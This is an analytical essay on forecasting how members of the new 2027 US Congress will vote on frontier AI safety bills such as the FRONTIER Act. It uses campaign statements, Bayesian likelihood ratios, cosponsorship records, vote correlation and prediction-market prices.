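Republican positions on frontier AI are scarcer. Public First looked for Republicans willing to support safeguards, but four of the five whom Gage names lost. The one who won, Ricketts, is on record about chips. This selection effect makes forecasting harder, because the Republicans most likely to have given helpful answers about safety rules will mostly not be in Congress to vote on them.

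## How to use campaign positions to forecast votes on frontier AI bills

A campaign statement about AI is useful for forecasting only if Congress votes on something close to it. Congressional leaders will largely decide whether that happens in 2027. Senate Democrats reelected Chuck Schumer as their leader on December 1, making him the next majority leader, and Hakeem Jeffries is the incoming Speaker of the House, according to MPR News' *Schumer is reelected Democratic leader, defeating an insurgent challenge from Van Hollen* (2026).

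Schumer's defeated rival, Chris Van Hollen of Maryland, had published a plan for AI legislation in response to a letter from John Hickenlooper of Colorado, who asked both men for a "day-one plan" on AI. *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan* (Giella, 2026) reports that he wanted the Senate to pass bills that would require independent evaluation of leading AI companies and hold developers liable for the risks they create. Sen. Hickenlooper's office (2026) also suggested that the Senate consider banning recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve their own capabilities without human direction.

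Schumer's best-known promise for the new Congress is about the energy costs of data centers. Two days after the election, he said that protecting consumers from those costs would be among his priorities, according to Claims Journal's *Democrats Planning Flood of AI Bills When They Take Control of Congress* (2026). A member's position on electricity costs is a poor guide to his or her vote on model testing.

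The likely committee chairs have their own plans. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, released a framework in October that gives the federal government a role in testing AI models (Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026)). In the House, Frank Pallone is in line to lead Energy and Commerce, and Zoe Lofgren wants to chair the Science Committee. Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026) described Democrats as divided between compromising with Republicans and seeking sweeping regulation.

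### The FRONTIER Act and its rivals

The most detailed bipartisan proposal is the FRONTIER Act, which Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced in July 2026 with five original cosponsors, including Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. Bills die when a Congress ends, so the sponsors will have to introduce it again. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office describes three tiers of developers, each with its own duties and those of the tiers below it.

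| Developer | Who qualifies | Main added duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Has trained, or begun training, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report on each new frontier model; report critical safety incidents |
| Large | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years | Publish and follow a safety framework; undergo a yearly outside audit |
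| Very large | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in such spending over three years | Let a federally licensed verifier assess its safety measures continuously |

The Secretary of Commerce could also suspend work on a model that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk." The bill defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In return, states could not impose new duties on developers in the areas the bill covers. According to the summary, this clause is aimed at California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and an Illinois law.

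The bill's text has already changed once. A June draft would have barred states from regulating the development of AI models for three years, and Chip Roy, a Texas Republican, called federal preemption a "non-starter," according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Public Knowledge, an advocacy group that had backed net neutrality rules, also opposed the draft. It endorsed the July bill after the sponsors narrowed the preemption clause, Capitol Releases reports.

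Trahan now calls the July bill's requirements "table stakes" and is writing another, stronger version. It would place independent evaluators inside the largest labs, require developers to report near misses, and let the government pause a model if its developer failed to adequately reduce a catastrophic risk. The July bill allowed a pause only when the danger was imminent, so a member could reasonably support one version and vote against the other.

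Two narrower proposals may be easier to pass. A bill from George Whitesides, a California Democrat, would direct a federal testing center to track how far AI systems carry out AI research themselves, according to Rep. Whitesides's office. Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, wants the government to get the information it needs when a high-capability system goes wrong (Capitol Releases). Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) reports that the two have joined Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, in launching a House caucus on AI safety and innovation. If bills like these pass almost unanimously, though, forecasters will learn as little from the votes as from those of 2025 and 2026.

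President Trump has repeatedly dismissed calls for mandatory AI rules. But in March he asked Congress for a framework that overrides state AI laws and keeps some safeguards, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Playbook Tests Congress’ Appetite for Bipartisan Action* (2026). Writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono argues in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (2026) that the veto creates an opening for light-touch rules. Trump will therefore probably insist on preemption before signing a bill, and preemption is also the clause most likely to lose a bill Democratic votes.

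### Will the promised vote take place?

As with privacy promises, the chance that a member's vote matches their stated position on AI depends on whether a bill gets a roll call, whether its text fits that position, and whether the member votes as stated. The numbers below are illustrative guesses, not estimates from data.

| Campaign statement | Roll call by the end of 2028 | Text matches, given a roll call | Votes as stated, given a match | All three |
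|---|---|---|---|---|
| Require independent testing of frontier models | 50% | 50% | 85% | 21% |
| Oppose federal limits on state AI laws | 50% | 20% | 80% | 8% |
| Ban superintelligence | 5% | 80% | 90% | 4% |

The first row is based on the assumption that testing is popular with the new majority but that leaders will rewrite the bill. In the second row, the bill's text rarely matches candidates' stated positions because sponsors tend to combine preemption with safety duties. The few candidates who want to ban superintelligence would probably vote for a ban, but leaders are unlikely to schedule a vote on one.

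In the first row, the member has a 21 percent chance of casting a matching vote and only about a 4 percent chance of breaking the promise (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.15). The remaining 75 percent is the chance that Congress never votes (50 percent) or votes on something different (25 percent). A forecaster can therefore give a confident answer to "If a clean testing bill reaches the floor, will she vote for it?" but usually can't to "Will she vote for a testing bill by 2028?"

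The three steps also affect each other. Leaders prefer to schedule bills that their members support, so if a testing bill reaches the floor, a Democrat who promised to vote for one is under less pressure to defect. A forecaster who estimates each step separately and multiplies the figures can therefore get a result that is too low. Congress may also hold several votes on testing over two years, giving the member more than one chance to vote on a bill that matches the promise.

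Scott Wiener, the new House member from California who wrote SB 53, shows how much the second step matters. He would surely have said on a questionnaire that he favors outside checks on frontier developers, and the FRONTIER Act requires them. But the bill's preemption clause would also stop states from adding new duties like those in his law. His record is a strong guide to his vote on an amendment to strike that clause, but a much weaker guide to his vote on final passage.

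Forecasters first need a recorded vote. Adam Hamilton, the new Democratic senator from Kansas, said during his campaign that he wouldn't support Schumer for leader, but Senate Democrats choose their leader by secret ballot, so outsiders can't check whether he kept his word. Much of the work on AI may also happen in private. Hickok and Rotenberg (2026) recall in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI* that Schumer held off-the-record meetings on AI for senators in 2023, when he last led the majority. They object to the lack of transparency, but private meetings also make forecasting harder because members can settle a bill's text without taking a public position on it.

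### Updating a forecast for one member

Once a vote looks likely, the best starting point is the chance of a yes that party alone suggests. The forecaster then adjusts it for the statement. The tool is Bayes' rule, which is simplest in odds, the chance of a yes divided by the chance of a no:

odds after = odds before × P(statement | votes yes) / P(statement | votes no)

The last fraction, the likelihood ratio, measures how much more often eventual supporters made the statement than eventual opponents did. Suppose the ratio is 2 and a Democrat has a 60 percent chance of voting for a compromise bill, based on party alone. The odds are 60 to 40, or 1.5. If that Democrat made the statement, the odds double to 3, which is a 75 percent chance.

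The same statement from a member whose party is nearly united is worth much less. These figures are illustrative too.

| Chance of a yes from party alone | After the statement | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | +5 points |
| 30% | 46% | +16 points |
| 60% | 75% | +15 points |
| 95% | 97% | +2 points |

A campaign statement raises the forecast most, by about 17 points, when the member's party alone suggests a roughly 41 percent chance of voting as the statement indicates. A forecaster with limited time should therefore read the statements of members whose party is divided on the bill. In 2027 those will probably include Republicans on any safety bill that Trump hasn't rejected, and Democrats on any bill that overrides state laws.

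Silence is also evidence. If 60 percent of eventual supporters made the statement and 30 percent of eventual opponents did, the ratio is again 2. For a member who said nothing, the ratio is 0.4 / 0.7, or 0.57, which lowers a 60 percent chance to 46 percent. This works only if the forecaster has searched thoroughly, because a missing web page or an unpublished questionnaire doesn't count as silence.

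The Swiss data on candidates' answers allow a rough check on the ratio of 2, because the members in that study voted yes about as often as they voted no. Firm yes answers matched the vote 91 percent of the time, which implies a ratio of about 10 (0.91 / 0.09). Weak yes answers matched 64 percent of the time, which implies a ratio of about 1.8, close to 2.

But that comparison overstates how much the statements add to a forecast. Most Swiss members who said yes belonged to parties that also voted yes, so the ratio of 10 partly reflects party. Starting from party and then multiplying by 10 counts the same evidence twice. I would treat 2 as a reasonable default for an ordinary yes answer and go higher only for someone like Wiener, who has already written a law on the subject.

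The same problem arises when a forecaster combines several signals. Suppose support from Public First, the super PAC network that favors safety rules, had a ratio of 1.5. Multiplying by both ratios would take the Democrat from 60 to 82 percent. But if the network chose that candidate because of the statement, its support adds no new information, and the forecast should stay at 75 percent.

### Which signals to trust

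The signals below run from the most to the least reliable for a single vote on a frontier AI bill in 2027.

| Rank | Signal | Reason for the rank | Who has it in January 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A contested vote on nearly the same question | The member has already had to choose on the record | Almost nobody in Congress; a few former state legislators |
| 2 | Cosponsoring the current text | It ties the member to specific wording, and colleagues notice defections | Nobody until sponsors reintroduce their bills |
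| 3 | Party, once its leaders have taken a side | On issues that divide the parties, it is right more than nine times in ten | Everyone, but only after the leaders choose |
| 4 | A specific campaign statement | A particular vote could contradict it | A minority of the winners |
| 5 | Donors | They reveal a general outlook, but AI donors have a short history | Most winners, to some degree |
| 6 | A vague statement | Almost any vote is consistent with it | Probably most winners who mentioned AI |

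Party ranks third as a predictor here because neither party's leaders have settled on a frontier AI bill. On a tax bill, it would rank first. If Schumer and Jeffries endorse an AI bill that Republican leaders reject, party should rank first for that vote too.

Past votes are the best evidence, but they may be less reliable after the presidency changes hands. Dozens of House Democrats voted differently on surveillance in 2026 than they had in 2024, under the previous president. A vote to give a federal agency power over AI labs could also depend on who runs the agency. The FRONTIER Act gives its emergency powers to the Secretary of Commerce, currently a Trump appointee, so some Democrats who want such powers may not want this administration to have them.

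Cosponsorship is a good guide to a member's vote only if the text they signed is the text that reaches the floor. Half the cosponsors of the 2013 surveillance reform bill voted against the version that leaders brought up, and the FRONTIER Act's sponsors are already rewriting their bill. Comparing the cosponsors of the old and new versions will be more informative than looking at either list alone. If Obernolte stays on a version that makes it easier for the government to pause models, other Republicans may follow.

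The order of the fourth and fifth signals is the least certain. Donor records predicted newcomers' overall voting better than questionnaire answers did, but most AI money is too new to be as informative. For a single bill on a new subject, a clear statement from the candidate probably predicts the vote better than donor records, though no study has tested this.

Members can also move up the table by taking more specific positions. Moran's essay on winning the AI race safely is consistent with almost any vote. His bill on reporting is much more specific, and a vote against a similar requirement in someone else's bill would be hard for him to explain.

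### From one member to 218, 60 or two-thirds

Adding up the members' probabilities gives the expected number of yes votes. If the House had 256 Democrats, each with a 90 percent chance of supporting a safety bill, and 179 Republicans, each with a 15 percent chance, the expected total would be 230 + 27, or 257. If everyone votes, that is well above the 218 needed to pass the bill and well below the 290 needed to override a veto.

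Members don't decide independently, because they hear the same briefings, follow the same leaders and react to the same news. If a forecast assumes they do, the total will rarely be more than 14 votes from 257, and the chance of reaching 290 will come out at around one in a million, which is far too low.

Now suppose there is a one-in-four chance that a serious AI incident happens before the vote, and that 54 percent of Republicans vote yes if it does and 2 percent if it doesn't. Each Republican's overall chance of voting yes is still 15 percent (0.25 × 0.54 + 0.75 × 0.02), so the individual forecasts haven't changed. But the House total is about 234 without an incident and about 327 with one, and the chance of a veto-proof majority rises from one in a million to about one in four. The expected total is still 257, but that result will almost never occur.

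Ed Mills, a policy analyst at the investment bank Raymond James, argues that a crisis could build enough support for legislation to overcome the president's opposition. "The probability of legislation is much higher than people anticipate," he told Reuters in an article that Claims Journal carried.

A vote forecast depends on whether senators decide independently or follow their leader. Suppose all 55 Democrats in the Senate vote to end debate on a bill, and ten Republicans each have a 50 percent chance of joining them. If the ten decide independently, the chance that at least five join and the bill reaches 60 votes is 62 percent. If one Democrat defects, the bill needs six Republicans and the chance falls to 38 percent. If all ten instead follow a leader who has a 50 percent chance of voting yes, the chance is 50 percent in both cases, and the senators' individual positions hardly matter.

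Defections could come from either end of the Democratic caucus. Abdul El-Sayed or Bernie Sanders might reject a compromise as too weak, and some of the new moderates from Republican-leaning states might oppose a strict bill. Campaign statements help identify these members, which matters because one or two of them can decide a cloture vote.

Errors in interpreting candidates' statements are also correlated. If congressional leaders add a preemption clause to a testing bill, every forecast that relied on a promise to support testing gets worse at once, and collecting the same promise from 50 more candidates would not help.

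Whether a bill will become law is harder to forecast than a single vote because the bill has to clear several steps. If it had a 60 percent chance at each of four steps, multiplying them would give it about a 13 percent chance overall (0.6⁴). That estimate can be too low because the steps aren't independent. For example, Trump is more likely to sign a bill that has won enough Republican votes to pass the Senate.

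Mills points out that Democrats could put AI rules into the routine bills that Congress has to pass every year. This would make a frontier AI law more likely but reduce the chance of a vote that shows where members stand on it, for the same reason that the House votes on the 2025 budget bill revealed so little. A forecaster could correctly predict that Congress will act without learning whether members kept their promises.

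### Existing forecasts

Prediction markets let people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, so the price can serve as a rough probability. On Polymarket, a contract on the United States enacting an AI safety bill before 2027 traded at about 26 to 28 cents on the dollar in April 2026, according to Orrery, a site that tracks such prices. *Understanding the Low Odds of a Federal AI Safety Bill by 2027* (Miller, 2026) reports that the price was 13 cents by the end of May.

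Neither price deserves much weight. Struct's *U.S. enacts AI safety bill before 2027?* listed about 600 traders and roughly $13,000 available to trade against, so a few confident buyers could have moved the price. The contract also defines a safety bill loosely enough that a law barring AI from certain uses, such as dealing with customers, would count even if it did nothing about frontier models.

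In June, Octagon AI reported a market price of 26 percent for the broader question of whether AI regulation would become law in 2026, while its own model estimated 32.6 percent. Octagon AI wrote that both "expect AI regulation to become law," but both figures put the chance at less than one in three. On Manifold, where people bet with play money, *Federal AI preemption passes by January 3, 2027?* stood at 38 percent in November 2025. A law that only penalized states for regulating AI would have counted, much like the moratorium the Senate removed 99 to 1 in July 2025.

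All of these contracts end by January 3, 2027, the day the new Congress begins, so they don't help forecast what it will do. They also cover only whether a law will pass, not how individual members will vote. A market on whether the FRONTIER Act will get a House roll call by the end of 2027 would be more useful, since it would supply the first number in the three-step forecast.

Informed observers disagree about what the new Congress will do on AI. Mills expects more from it than most people do. Klaassen, Klonick and Smith (2026) write in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* that the midterms could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight without ending the patchwork of state laws. Newsweek reports that Thomas Massie, a Kentucky Republican who is leaving Congress, wrote in reply to Anthropic's chief executive that he doesn't think Congress "will ever bite the hand that feeds it."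 None of them gives a probability, so it will be hard to tell later who was right.

### Records to collect before the first vote

By the end of 2028, researchers could properly test whether candidates' AI promises predict their votes, but some of the evidence will soon disappear. The most urgent task is to save copies of every winner's campaign site as it stood on election day, along with questionnaire answers, signed pledges and interviews, recording the date and exact wording of each. Public First's questionnaire would be especially useful if the group agreed to release the answers.

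Researchers should also record the winning candidates who said nothing about AI. Without them, nobody can work out how much more often supporters made a statement than opponents did, and the likelihood ratio of 2 will stay a guess. To estimate the ratio reliably, people who don't know how the members voted should judge whether each statement was specific or vague.

Once Congress meets, the record should include every version of each bill, the date each cosponsor joined or withdrew, votes on amendments and procedure as well as final passage, and the dates when party leaders and the president took positions. The dates of those positions are needed to test the skeptics' view of unsettled issues, which would gain support if candidates' statements predicted votes before those dates but not after.

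Before each vote, forecasters should then publish two probabilities of a yes vote for each member, one based on party alone and one that also uses the member's statement. The Brier score, a standard measure of forecast accuracy, is the squared difference between the probability and the result (1 for yes, 0 for no), so lower is better. For the Democrat in the earlier example, a yes vote would give the party forecast a score of 0.16 and the updated forecast 0.06. A no vote would give them 0.36 and 0.56.

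If 75 percent is the true chance, the average scores are 0.21 and 0.19. It would take about 130 independent votes to distinguish that difference from luck. A single roll call could include 130 members who had made a statement, but their votes would not be independent, for the same reasons that the totals are hard to predict. A convincing test therefore needs several contested roll calls on different AI bills, and Congress has not yet held any.
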